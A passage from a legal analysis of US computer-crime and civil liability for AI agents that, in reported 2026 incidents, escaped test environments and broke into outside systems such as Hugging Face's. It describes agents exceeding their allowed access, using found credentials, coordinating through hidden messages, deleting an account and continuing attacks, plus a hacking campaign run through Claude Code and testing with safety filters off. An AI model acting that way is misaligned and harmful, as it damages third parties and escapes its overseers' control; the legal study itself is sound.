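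These assumptions favour the prosecutor. The risk varies between runs, because it depends on whether the model has a route to the internet, and it changes when the company fixes a fault. Runs are also not always independent. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined one attack because they were exchanging messages, so counting them as 700 separate accidents would greatly exaggerate the risk of the next test. Most importantly, Anthropic made no such calculation beforehand, because it did not know that the incidents had happened.

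Adding up small risks also raises a legal difficulty. The developer of a skyscraper may know from industry statistics that a worker will probably die during construction, but nobody thinks she knowingly kills him. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts avoids this result by limiting substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knows the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group within a limited area. The potential victims of an escaped agent include almost everyone with a computer on the internet. A prosecutor would do better to focus on one decision, such as launching tens of thousands of agents on the same night, than on years of testing.

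A Swiss art collective came closer to practical certainty that its software would do something illegal. Voss describes the collective's Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that was given $100 in bitcoin each week to buy random items from illegal online markets. In 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. The purchase can hardly have surprised the artists, but the police dropped the case after three months and returned everything except the drugs. The outcome has no authority in an American court, and the police may have thought the case was not worth pursuing.

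Even a company that is practically certain its agents will break in somewhere might not meet the CFAA's intent requirement. The Senate committee behind the 1986 change from "knowingly" to "intentionally" wanted the Act to reach people whose "conscious objective" was to enter without permission. A company that is certain of a break-in but does not want one has no such objective. A private claimant would argue that intent includes substantial certainty, as it normally does in tort law. But a court would have to apply the same meaning in criminal cases, which is a reason for caution.

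### Adding up what employees knew

Perhaps no one at OpenAI understood the whole danger, but several people each knew part of it. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the main authority for combining employees' knowledge and attributing it to the company. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank filed no reports. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the rule. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, and an appeals court approved the instruction. The court reasoned that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, and should not escape liability by doing so.

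If we add up the published facts in this way, OpenAI knew by early July that agents had reached the internet in May, that agents had taken over the internal package service in June, and that they were leaving each other messages. It also knew that it was about to resume cybersecurity tests with models that lacked their usual protections. These facts are damaging, but no employee is known to have been aware of the crucial fact that agents were going to enter Hugging Face's servers or were already inside them. Combining what employees knew therefore does not show that OpenAI knew this.

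The answers to some congressional questions could add to the list. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the company learned that agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and when its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, learned of the breaches. Agents had used Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site on May 26. If anyone at OpenAI noticed this at the time and said nothing, the company would find it much harder to claim that what happened in July was a surprise.

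Intent has to be proved separately from knowledge. In *Bank of New England*, the prosecution also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, and the court did not infer this merely from what employees collectively knew. The jury could consider whether an individual employee had acted wilfully or whether the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Later courts have been more sceptical of combining employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the government prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims by pooling the innocent knowledge of different employees. For the CFAA, a prosecutor would probably have to find at least one person who intended the entry into Hugging Face's systems, because combining what several engineers knew would not show that any of them intended it.

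### Published warnings

OpenAI had also published some of what it knew. The paper that introduced ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking in July, came out on May 11 with authors from universities, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Voss points to two of its findings. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden items that prove a successful attack, but only 120 counted, because it got the other 90 by exploiting a weakness other than the one assigned. When the researchers switched OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, the filters blocked the model before its first action in 88.2% of runs, and it never got beyond looking around in the rest.

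Voss goes too far in saying that the paper predicted "exactly this behavior". The 90 disqualified successes show that the model would ignore the assigned route to its target, but it stayed within the exercise and did not attack a third party's system. The finding about the filters is worse for OpenAI. The company had evidence in May that they stopped every attempted exploit in the experiment, and it ran the July test without them.

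OpenAI could answer that a test cannot measure hacking ability if a filter stops the model before it starts. Above the Law compares the July test to a crash test, in which removing the brakes does not make the crash a crime, and adds that OpenAI had tried to contain the models. The comparison is fair on intent. It helps OpenAI less on whether it took enough care, because crash testers make sure a wall will stop the car, and OpenAI had learned in May and June that its containment had gaps.

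Three older cases discussed by Just Security show how far warnings can help prove a defendant's mental state. In *People v. Knoller*, a California woman's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. She had ignored advice to muzzle and train them. The state's supreme court held that she could be guilty of murder if she was aware of endangering life, even if she did not know that a death was highly probable. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, although prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect. The Justice Department charged FedEx with drug offences in 2014 after officials had repeatedly warned the company that it was carrying packages for illegal pharmacies, but dropped the case four days into the trial. The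 judge had doubted that prosecutors could prove the company knew the drugs were illegal and intended them to be distributed illegally.

Repeated warnings helped the prosecutors most in *Knoller*, where the law required only awareness of a danger. The prosecutors in the FedEx case had to prove more, and the CFAA's access offences are closer to that case. Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible if he leaves its cage unlocked. Nelson is right, but lawyers would normally establish that responsibility through tort law or a crime of recklessness, without claiming that the owner wanted the tiger to get out.

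### A first incident and a fifth

Several lawyers think each incident will weaken the companies' position. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose model did this could say it did not know this was possible. He considers a repetition after a second, third or fourth case "at a minimum knowing". Calo told a television station that anticipation "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now that such incidents have begun.

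Kajunju is right that claims of ignorance will stop being believable, but knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it will. A surgeon knows that patients sometimes die on the operating table without knowing that the next one will. Repeated intrusions make it easy to prove that a company knew of the risk, which matters a great deal for negligence claims and, once intentional access is proved, for the reckless-damage offence. They do not by themselves prove that anyone intended the next one. Most of the known intrusions also took place before OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21, so other developers could not have learned from it in time. OpenAI, however, had its own warnings in May and June.

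How much a developer could learn from one incident about the next also depends on the cause. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the facts and configurations of the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute incidents "differ materially". OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's models found a connection that should have been closed, and the Institute had opened the connection on purpose. A developer could argue that a flaw in another company's package service taught it nothing about a configuration error in its own tests. That argument is reasonable for the technical details, but weaker for the general lesson that a model with a hacking task may use any connection it can find.

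The table sets out how a court might treat a developer whose agent breaks into an outsider's server, depending on what its staff knew.

| What the staff knew | Most that this is likely to prove | Intentional access? |
|---|---|---|
| No agent had ever left a test | Negligence, if they should have foreseen it | No |
| An agent had escaped, and they had fixed the route and trusted the fix | Recklessness, if they were aware that other routes probably existed | No |
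| They strongly suspected that an agent was inside an outsider's system and avoided checking | Knowledge, through wilful blindness | Uncertain; stronger if they wanted the agent to continue |
| Agents had broken into outside systems in nearly every similar run, and they started another unchanged | Knowledge, through practical certainty | Uncertain; the 1986 Senate report points against it |
| They saw the agent inside an outsider's server and chose to let it continue | Intent from that moment | Probably yes |

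On the published facts, OpenAI belongs in the second row and Anthropic in the first. Anthropic would no longer belong in the first row if it repeated the same tests. When it re-ran its research model from the point where it had stopped its real attack, the model carried on in 94.5% of attempts. Engineers who knew that figure and put the model back in the same position, with a live connection to the same organisation, would have trouble saying they expected it to stop.

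The prosecution's case is clearest in the last row, but it depends on someone monitoring the agent. A developer that monitors its agents in real time may discover an intrusion while it is happening, and if it doesn't then stop the agent, it risks being found to have intended what follows. A developer that monitors nothing will learn of the intrusion from the victim, as OpenAI largely did. Not monitoring therefore gives a developer a legal advantage, which the doctrine of wilful blindness removes only if the developer already suspected what it would find.

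## What harm a victim must show to sue under federal law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue only over certain kinds of harm, so a victim of an AI agent's intrusion could prove every element of an offence under the Act and still lose a civil case. Under subsection (g), as printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a claimant must prove a violation of the Act, "damage or loss" resulting from it, and one of five listed harms. Most claimants rely on the first, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

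A victim bringing a civil claim has to prove the same mental state as a prosecutor would. This makes a claim harder than Cohen and colleagues make it sound when they suggest that victims of the 2026 incidents could seek damages "under theories of recklessness or foreseeability".

### Damage and loss

The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or systems, and loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", such as the cost of investigation and repair. Lost revenue and other consequential costs count as loss only if they arise "because of interruption of service".

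A claimant needs to show only damage or loss, not both. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021) illustrated this with a dispute over shared login credentials. The claimant had paid for a technical investigation and also wanted the income it had expected from 134 customers who switched to a rival product. The cost of the investigation easily fits the definition of loss, but income from lost customers usually doesn't. The Commercial Division Blog (2017) describes a case in which a company said a competitor had taken its trade secrets, used them to improve its own product and poached customers. The court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover such losses. In *Fish v. Tesla* (2022), car owners complained that a software update had reduced their batteries' capacity. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the court applied a "narrow conception of loss", limited to the reasonable cost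 of restoring a system, and did not count the fall in the batteries' value.

In *Van Buren*, Barrett wrote that the definitions of "damage" and "loss" both "focus on technological harms", such as corrupted files. At least one court has since treated this remark as a requirement. In *X (Formerly Twitter) v CCDH*, a federal judge in California dismissed X's claim for the cost of investigating how a campaign group had used someone else's login to get data about the platform, because the loss did not come from technical harm.

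A developer could cite that ruling against a victim whose files its agent had only read. The victim would have a good answer, because the definition of loss expressly includes the cost of "responding to an offense", and the offence of obtaining information does not require any damage. X also had no system of its own to check or repair, because its data was on another company's servers. A company that finds an intruder on its own servers has to work out what the intruder did, even if it was very little. The three companies that Gemini entered might need this argument, since Google's model reportedly took nothing. Hugging Face would not, because it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

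### Whether copying data is damage

Courts have disagreed about whether copying a file without altering the original counts as damage. In *Shurgard v. Safeguard* (2000), a federal judge in Seattle held that copying trade secrets could impair the "integrity" of the data even though nobody had altered it. A federal judge in Orlando took the opposite view in *ResDev v. Lot Builders* (2005), where a property company accused two former insiders of taking its database of available building lots. He read "integrity" to mean that data is whole and usable, which it remains after being copied.

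Presnell's reading fits the statute better. Security engineers traditionally distinguish between confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping it accessible), and the statute's definition of damage mentions only integrity and availability. Congress used the word "confidentiality" in the extortion offence in the same section, so it could have included it in the definition of damage. The chapter *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* in an older Justice Department manual for prosecutors likewise treats obtaining information as an offence against confidentiality and discusses the damage offences separately.

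If copying is not damage, an agent that only reads and copies data commits none of the three (a)(5) offences, because they all require damage. Prosecutors would lose the reckless-damage charge, but victims could still sue over the information the agent obtained and claim their response costs as loss.

Several of the 2026 intrusions went beyond copying. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account, which is plainly damage. OpenAI's agents started their own programs on Hugging Face's machines. A court could find that this impaired the machines' integrity, because Hugging Face could no longer rely on them to run only its own software.

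### Reaching $5,000

Staff time is often enough to reach the $5,000 threshold. Suppose an agent breaks into a small company's server, and three engineers each spend 16 hours finding out what it did and repairing the server. If their time is worth $120 an hour, the loss is 3 × 16 × $120 = $5,760, and the company can sue. Ten hours of work in total would be a loss of only $1,200, which is below the threshold.

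A company can count the time of its own engineers as well as that of outside contractors. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit let a jury put an hourly value on the time that an internet provider's salaried employees spent repairing damage done by a former colleague. Facebook reached the $5,000 threshold against Power Ventures with the hours its staff spent investigating and responding. But the cost must be reasonable, so a company that also buys a better firewall may have trouble counting the upgrade.

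The Ninth Circuit held in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded* (2004) that a victim can combine losses from several intrusions to reach the $5,000 minimum (Gelman, 2004, *Ninth Circuit holds that Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not require*). Under that ruling, a victim of many agents at once, such as Hugging Face, would not have to work out which of about 700 agents caused each hour of its engineers' work.

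A private claimant can count other people's losses as well as its own towards the threshold, which refers to loss to "1 or more persons". But the next words allow "only" the United States to add losses from a related course of conduct affecting other protected computers. The natural reading is that private claimants can combine different people's losses from an intrusion into the same computer, while only the government can combine losses across computers.

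If an agent breaks into one server that ten small businesses share, and each spends $600 on the consequences, their combined loss is $6,000 and any of them can sue. If the owners of the fifteen systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package had also spent $600 each, the total would be $9,000, but because it would be spread over fifteen computers, only a prosecutor could clearly rely on it. Class actions might let private claimants combine such losses. According to Seyfarth, the court in the *Porsche* case, which concerned a car's software update, accepted that the owner had adequately alleged more than $5,000 in losses both for himself and for the class. Because his own alleged losses were enough, the ruling is weak support for a claimant who needs to count other people's.

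A claimant can sue without owning the computer. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), the Ninth Circuit allowed people to sue over access to emails stored with their internet provider, reasoning that an intrusion can harm people with rights to data on the machine. The Hugging Face user whose 731 MB private file the agents took could therefore sue and could probably count Hugging Face's costs towards the threshold.

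The other four listed harms have no minimum amount:

- actual or potential interference with somebody's medical care
- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage to a federal government computer used for justice, defence or national security

A hospital whose patient records an agent had altered could sue without counting its engineers' hours to prove its loss. The criminal provision this list comes from also includes damage to ten or more computers in a year, but subsection (g) leaves that harm out. If the package damaged all fifteen systems, a prosecutor could rely on that number alone, but the systems' owners would have to show one of the listed harms to sue.

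### Money, deadlines and court orders

A claimant that relies only on the $5,000 threshold can recover only "economic damages". In *Creative Computing*, the Ninth Circuit said that the term excludes compensation for death, injury or mental distress but can include lost business and goodwill. Alston & Bird also list investigation, repair and business losses among the things a victim of an AI agent might recover. The courts that rejected claims for lost business were applying the definition of "loss", which also determines whether the threshold is met, so a claimant is safest reaching $5,000 with response costs and then asking for lost business as well. The person whose details an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read during its January intrusion would probably recover nothing, however upset she was, unless the intrusion had cost her money.

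The claimant must sue within two years of the act or of "the discovery of the damage". According to the law firm Goodwin (2018), the two-year period starts when the victim learns of the unauthorised access or the damage, even if it does not yet know who was responsible. Goodwin cites *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015), in which a federal appeals court warned that a victim who takes more than two years to identify the intruder may be too late to sue. This could easily happen to victims of AI agents, because an agent's traffic may not reveal whose model produced it.

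The wording could also hurt victims whose data an agent only copied. If copying is not damage, a developer could argue that there was no damage to discover, so the two years began with the intrusion. A victim of an intrusion in January 2026 would then have to sue by January 2028, even if it first heard about the intrusion from Anthropic in late July 2026. Under Goodwin's version of the rule, which also counts from discovery of the access, that victim would have about six more months.

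Subsection (g) also allows injunctions, but a claimant seeking one before trial must show that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair. Amazon failed on this point too in its case against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court found Amazon's evidence weak and abstract because it rested on the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best product or price for a shopper.

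Victims of an escaped agent would have difficulty getting an injunction, because they would have to show that they are likely to be attacked again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction against police chokeholds to a man whom officers had choked, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. A company that an agent attacked because of its name would have much the same problem. Hugging Face has a better case than most, since OpenAI's agents used its users' credentials in May and again in July. A non-profit group has already asked a court to order OpenAI to prevent further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

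### The exclusion for negligent design

The last sentence of subsection (g) bars any civil action under the Act for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware" (software built into a device). Developers are likely to rely on this sentence, because a model is software and most people would blame its escape on careless engineering.

Congress added the exclusion in October 2001, after buyers of faulty products had begun to sue under the Act. In the best-known case, *Shaw v. Toshiba America Information Systems, Inc.* (E.D. Tex. 1999), laptop owners alleged that faulty code in Toshiba's floppy-disk controllers could corrupt their files without warning. Toshiba argued that "transmission" in the Act meant sending code from one computer to another, but the judge held that selling a machine containing the code could also be a transmission. Toshiba settled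 for about $2.1 billion. In *In re America Online, Inc. Version 5.0 Software Litigation* (2001), customers who had installed a new version of AOL's program combined a claim under the Act with claims for negligence and defective design. The timing suggests that Congress wanted to keep ordinary product complaints out of an anti-hacking law.

If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could argue that its models were persistent and ready to leave the test because of their training, and that training is how developers design a model. The agents got out through a flaw in the package service, which is also software. On this view, Hugging Face would be suing OpenAI for designing two pieces of software badly.

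Hugging Face would answer that it was suing over what OpenAI did with the software. OpenAI chose to run the models without their usual protections, and to resume testing days after it discovered the takeover of the package service. A carmaker that drives its own badly designed car into a house is liable as the driver, whether or not it is also liable as the designer. This answer is persuasive because the exclusion mentions design and manufacture but not use. It would also work against Anthropic, because leaving a particular test connected to the internet is closer to operating software than to designing it. Irregular could object that its business is designing test environments.

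The exclusion also covers only negligence, and courts have let lawsuits over deliberate design decisions proceed. In *Kalow & Springnut v. Commence*, a customer alleged that a software company had hidden a "time bomb" in its product to make the product stop working. *CFAA requires intent to cause harm, not merely intent to transmit*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, describes a 2008 ruling that the company must have intended to cause harm, not merely to send the code. The following year, according to *New Jersey federal court rules that allegation of time bomb in software* (2009), the court held that the alleged time bomb was enough to show such intent and let the case continue.

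Courts have also allowed claims over updates that manufacturers chose to send out. *Sony's EULA did not protect it from liability under CFAA*, a post on internetcases, describes a claim that went forward after an update permanently disabled the customer's device. According to Michigan Technology Law Review's *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point* (2019), iPhone owners also sued Apple over updates that they said had slowed their phones. Their claim of intentional damage survived, but their claim of unauthorised access did not, because they had chosen to install the updates.

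None of these cases was decided on the basis of the exclusion, and no court has applied it to an AI model. It may add little to a developer's defence, because a claimant who has proved a violation of the Act has already proved more than negligence. It is more useful to a developer as evidence of what Congress intended. If a victim asked a court to treat a badly contained test as "intentional" access, the developer could reply that Congress considered careless software companies in 2001 and decided that nobody should sue them under this Act. The more a victim relies on flawed training and weak isolation, the more its case resembles the negligence claims that Congress excluded. It can avoid the exclusion by concentrating on how the company ran the model, but it must still show that someone intended the break-in.

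### Hugging Face's decision

Hugging Face has the clearest losses of any known victim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on July 31 that the company did not want to sue. He explained that a "tiny startup" of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will (Novak 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He also said that AI needed more collaboration, but he insisted that the attack was a crime and that companies must be accountable for such mistakes. Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

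The decision makes financial sense. If half of Hugging Face's staff had each spent 100 hours responding to the attack at $120 an hour, the response would have cost $1.2 million, just over 1% of what it asked for. A claim for lost business could increase that amount, but the Act does not make a losing defendant pay the winner's legal fees.

Delangue's public comments could also cause difficulties if he later decided to sue. In an interview with CBS News, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), he said that OpenAI's engineers had built an autonomous system and "made some mistakes". He compared it to a dishwasher, which can go wrong because it leaks, usually a design fault, or because someone puts the wrong product in it, a mistake in operation. Each side could quote half of the comparison, but neither half describes an intentional break-in. Delangue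 did not give up the company's right to sue by saying that he did not want to, and Hugging Face has until about mid-July 2028 to decide.

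## When a customer, not the developer, was running the model

In most of the 2026 intrusions, the developer or its contractor was running the model, but customers run many agents. A customer may tell an agent to hack somebody, make a harmless request that the agent fulfils by breaking in, or send it to a website whose owner bans agents. The legal positions of both the developer and the customer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depend on which of these happened.

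### Customers who set out to hack

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, the group used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers divided the work into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping to fix security weaknesses. People supervised, but Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to extracting data.

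Arguing that software did most of the work would not help the hackers, because they intended the break-ins. Just Security's guide for criminal lawyers compares an AI's help to that of a human accomplice, which does not make the main offender less guilty. Anthropic is very unlikely to be a direct violator. *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated an agent as its user's tool, and the hackers used Claude against their targets, so under that reasoning the hackers, rather than Anthropic, accessed the computers.

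A prosecutor would therefore have to treat Anthropic as an accomplice. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it. Supplying the model that finds the security holes probably satisfies the first requirement. But the helper must also know about the planned crime early enough to withdraw. Nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the campaign before the company detected it.

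The law is less clear about a supplier who knows of a customer's criminal purpose but does not care whether the crime succeeds. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must want the crime to succeed. Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, another appeals court reasoned that a seller may not ignore a buyer's criminal purpose once he knows of it. The Supreme Court later adopted Hand's formula, but in *Rosemond* it declined to say whether a gun dealer is an accomplice if he sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how it will be used. A developer that kept serving a customer after discovering the customer's hacking campaign would be in a similar position to the gun dealer.

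Suppliers have usually been convicted for doing more than selling. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), officials had warned a drug company that small-town doctors were using it as a source of illegal morphine. The company kept promoting bulk orders and mailing one such doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The Supreme Court held that a jury could infer that the company meant to help him break the law. Just Security describes a more recent example, in which staff at the classified advertising site Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Three Backpage officers were convicted at trial. Prosecutors dropped their charges against FedEx, which had given illegal pharmacies the same service as its other customers.

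Just Security concludes that courts look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. The last two factors favour the developer of a general-purpose model. The first is less favourable, because a model that writes an attack for a particular server gives more specific help than Backpage's staff did. But detailed help matters because it suggests that a person wanted the crime to succeed, and nobody at the developer chose these details.

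Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, is the clearest example of a toolmaker who went to prison. He sold NanoCore, a $25 program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and was sentenced to 33 months for aiding and abetting computer intrusions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*. Prosecutors said he knew what his customers intended and acted "with the purpose of furthering" it, according to Graham Cluley's *NanoCore’s author didn’t hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway*. They did not accuse him of attacking anyone himself. A company that stripped a model of its safeguards and advertised it on criminal forums would be in much the same position as Huddleston, unlike a company that sold the same model to security firms for testing their clients' networks.

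### Whether victims can sue the supplier

Trial courts disagree about whether victims can sue someone under the CFAA for aiding and abetting a violation. In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking Holdings Inc* (2022), Judge William Bryson, sitting in Delaware, listed five decisions against such claims and three in favour, and found no appeals court that had decided the point. The five decisions against are more persuasive, because Congress expressly allowed victims of terrorism to sue those who help terrorists but has never done the same in the CFAA.

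State law may not make the developer liable either. In *Greenburg v. Wray* (2023), a man sued people who had opened his private Google Drive folder using a web address that his son had accidentally revealed. A federal judge in Arizona let the CFAA claim proceed but dismissed his state-law claims for conspiracy and for aiding and abetting, because those claims require an underlying tort and a violation of a federal statute is not a tort.

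A court that did allow aiding claims would probably look to *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an ISIS member killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". In 2025 the Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales by dealers they failed to cut off.

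*Taamneh* protects AI developers less than it protects social networks. Justice Clarence Thomas explained that courts can infer culpable help more easily "when there is a direct nexus between the defendant's acts and the tort" (Courthouse News). The family did not claim that ISIS had used Twitter to plan the nightclub attack, whereas Claude carried out most of the espionage campaign. The Court also left room for claims against suppliers of unusually dangerous goods, citing *Direct Sales*, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the ruling "narrow in important respects" (Akerman's *SCOTUS Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS*).

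A victim could argue that a model able to break into a bank is as dangerous as morphine. The developer would answer that banks buy the same capability to test their own defences. The victim would also need evidence that the developer knew something about this particular customer. In *Direct Sales*, the size of the doctor's orders indicated that he was distributing the drug illegally, but a hacker's requests can look much like a security tester's.

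Many courts have accepted a different theory, under which a company that directs, encourages or induces someone else to break into a computer is liable as if it had done so itself. Ryanair accused Booking.com and other travel sites of getting outside companies to collect flight data from the part of Ryanair's website that requires an account. Bryson let most of the claims proceed. He saw no reason a company should be liable for inducing an employee to break in but not for inducing a contractor.

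A jury found that Booking.com had induced one of these companies, Etraveli, to violate the Act (JD Supra's *Ryanair Wins Jury Verdict Against Booking.Com*). Bryson overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had proved only $2,457.72 of the required $5,000 in losses, according to *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Ryanair appealed, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports.

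Inducement is a poor fit for the espionage campaign, because Anthropic did not encourage anyone to spy. It fits better when a supplier builds its product for intrusion, and such a supplier may even be liable as a direct violator. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware called Pegasus. Its clients used a modified version of WhatsApp to send files that let them monitor their targets. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2024), WhatsApp accused NSO of sending malware to about 1,400 devices and of conspiring with its clients.

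Ravia and Hammer (2025) explain in *NSO Found Liable for Violating the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* that the court found NSO itself liable under the CFAA. NSO has appealed, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). A developer that designed an agent to get past one named company's security would resemble NSO more than Anthropic.

### Harmless requests

OpenAI's agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got into the Australian portal. Suppose a consultancy gives an agent the same task, and the agent bypasses a government website's security. The consultancy probably accessed the website, because it was using the tool, but neither it nor anyone at the developer intended the access to be unauthorised. Section 2(a) would not apply to the developer, because there was no crime for it to assist.

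A victim might sue the consultancy as though the agent were its employee. In *Ryanair*, Bryson read two earlier decisions as protecting a principal who neither knew about a violation nor was involved in it. One concerned a hospital whose doctor had looked at a patient's records without permission. Bryson noted that other courts hold employers liable for whatever employees do within the scope of their jobs. But those employees were people, with intentions that a court could treat as the employer's. Under current law, probably neither the consultancy nor the developer violated the CFAA.

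Whether the customer is liable could depend on her exact instructions. If she tells an agent to get a competitor's unpublished prices "whatever it takes", a jury could infer that she was willing to have it break in. Many agents also ask for approval before they run a command. If an agent asks to log in with an administrator's password it has found, and the customer reads the request and agrees, she has chosen to have it enter. If she approves the request without reading it, she is careless, which is not enough for liability unless she suspected what it said and avoided looking (wilful blindness). The record of her approvals could be the most important evidence in the case. It would also help the developer by showing that the decision was hers.

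### Websites that forbid agents

A customer who sends an agent to a particular online shop clearly intends to access it, so the dispute is about whether the agent had permission. If the shop forbids agents only in its terms of service, the customer has probably not violated the CFAA, at least in the Ninth Circuit. Without a violation by the customer, the developer cannot be liable as an accomplice.

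The customer is more likely to be liable if the shop has closed her account and told her to stay away. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit said that "the enlisting of a third party to aid in access will not excuse liability", so using an agent to get back in should not excuse her either. The agent's developer ordinarily would not know about the ban, and without that knowledge it could not be an accomplice.

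Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was harder because Amazon barred the developer but still welcomed the shoppers. The inducement cases contain two versions of the rule, which would lead to different results here. Bryson wrote of inducing others "to commit violations of the CFAA", and a shopper who is allowed to use her own account commits no violation. But the test in some of the decisions he cited is only whether the defendant induced somebody to enter a computer that the *defendant* was not allowed to enter. Read literally, that version would make Perplexity liable for encouraging authorised shoppers to visit Amazon.

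Bryson's version is more sensible. The broader version makes sense when a company gets a rival's employee to fetch trade secrets, because the employee is collecting them for the company, but a shopper is buying things for herself. If her permission did not count, a shop that quarrelled with a browser maker could make the browser's advertising a federal offence.

### Ticketmaster v. RMG

In an older case, *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc* (2007), RMG sold ticket brokers software that searched Ticketmaster's site and requested tickets automatically. One broker made more than 600,000 requests in a day through internet addresses registered to RMG. RMG too compared its product to a browser, Internet Explorer, and said that any court order should apply to the people using it. A federal judge in Los Angeles still granted an injunction against RMG.

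Ticketmaster said that brokers had to log in to RMG's systems to use the software, while RMG said that brokers ran it on their own computers. The judge did not need to resolve this because she thought RMG was probably liable for its customers' copyright infringement either way. RMG had advertised "stealth technology" that hid a broker's internet address "so you never get blocked by Ticketmaster", and a former customer testified that RMG's representatives had helped him get around Ticketmaster's security. The judge also thought that RMG itself had probably accessed Ticketmaster's computers without permission, but Ticketmaster had not shown that this caused $5,000 of harm, so she based the injunction on copyright and contract law. RMG later lost by default and owed $18.2 million (Proskauer's *Facebook Takes a Page from Ticketmaster's Playbook* (2009)).

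Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post about the *Perplexity* ruling, asks whether Ticketmaster should have pursued only RMG's customers, or whether Amazon should win under some other law. The second is more convincing, because *RMG* is weak authority on the CFAA. The judge discussed the Act for little more than a page and did not distinguish RMG's access from its customers' access. She also relied on breaches of Ticketmaster's terms, which the Ninth Circuit has since said are not enough by themselves to establish liability under the Act.

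The case is more useful for showing what evidence could make a supplier responsible. RMG sent its customers' requests through its own addresses, its staff helped customers defeat security measures, and it marketed the product as able to defeat them. Perplexity's refusal to identify its Assistant is evidence of the same kind, but much weaker.

### Where the agent runs

Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes from *Amazon v. Perplexity* that developers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. The table shows how three common designs affect the developer.

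| Where the agent runs | Which computer contacts the target | Does the developer access the target? | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the customer's browser, with instructions from the developer's servers | The customer's | Probably not, after *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The screenshots and requests that the browser sends it |
| On the developer's servers | The developer's | Unsettled | Potentially everything the agent does |
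| On the customer's own machines, using a downloaded model | The customer's | No | Nothing, unless the customer reports it |

Wilson Sonsini's advice is sensible, but who controls the agent should still matter more than where it runs. A cloud company is not the intruder when a customer attacks a bank from a rented server, and the same should be true of a developer whose servers run a customer's agent. The developer's legal position is weaker if it does more than a cloud company would, such as by storing customers' passwords and deciding which sites to enter.

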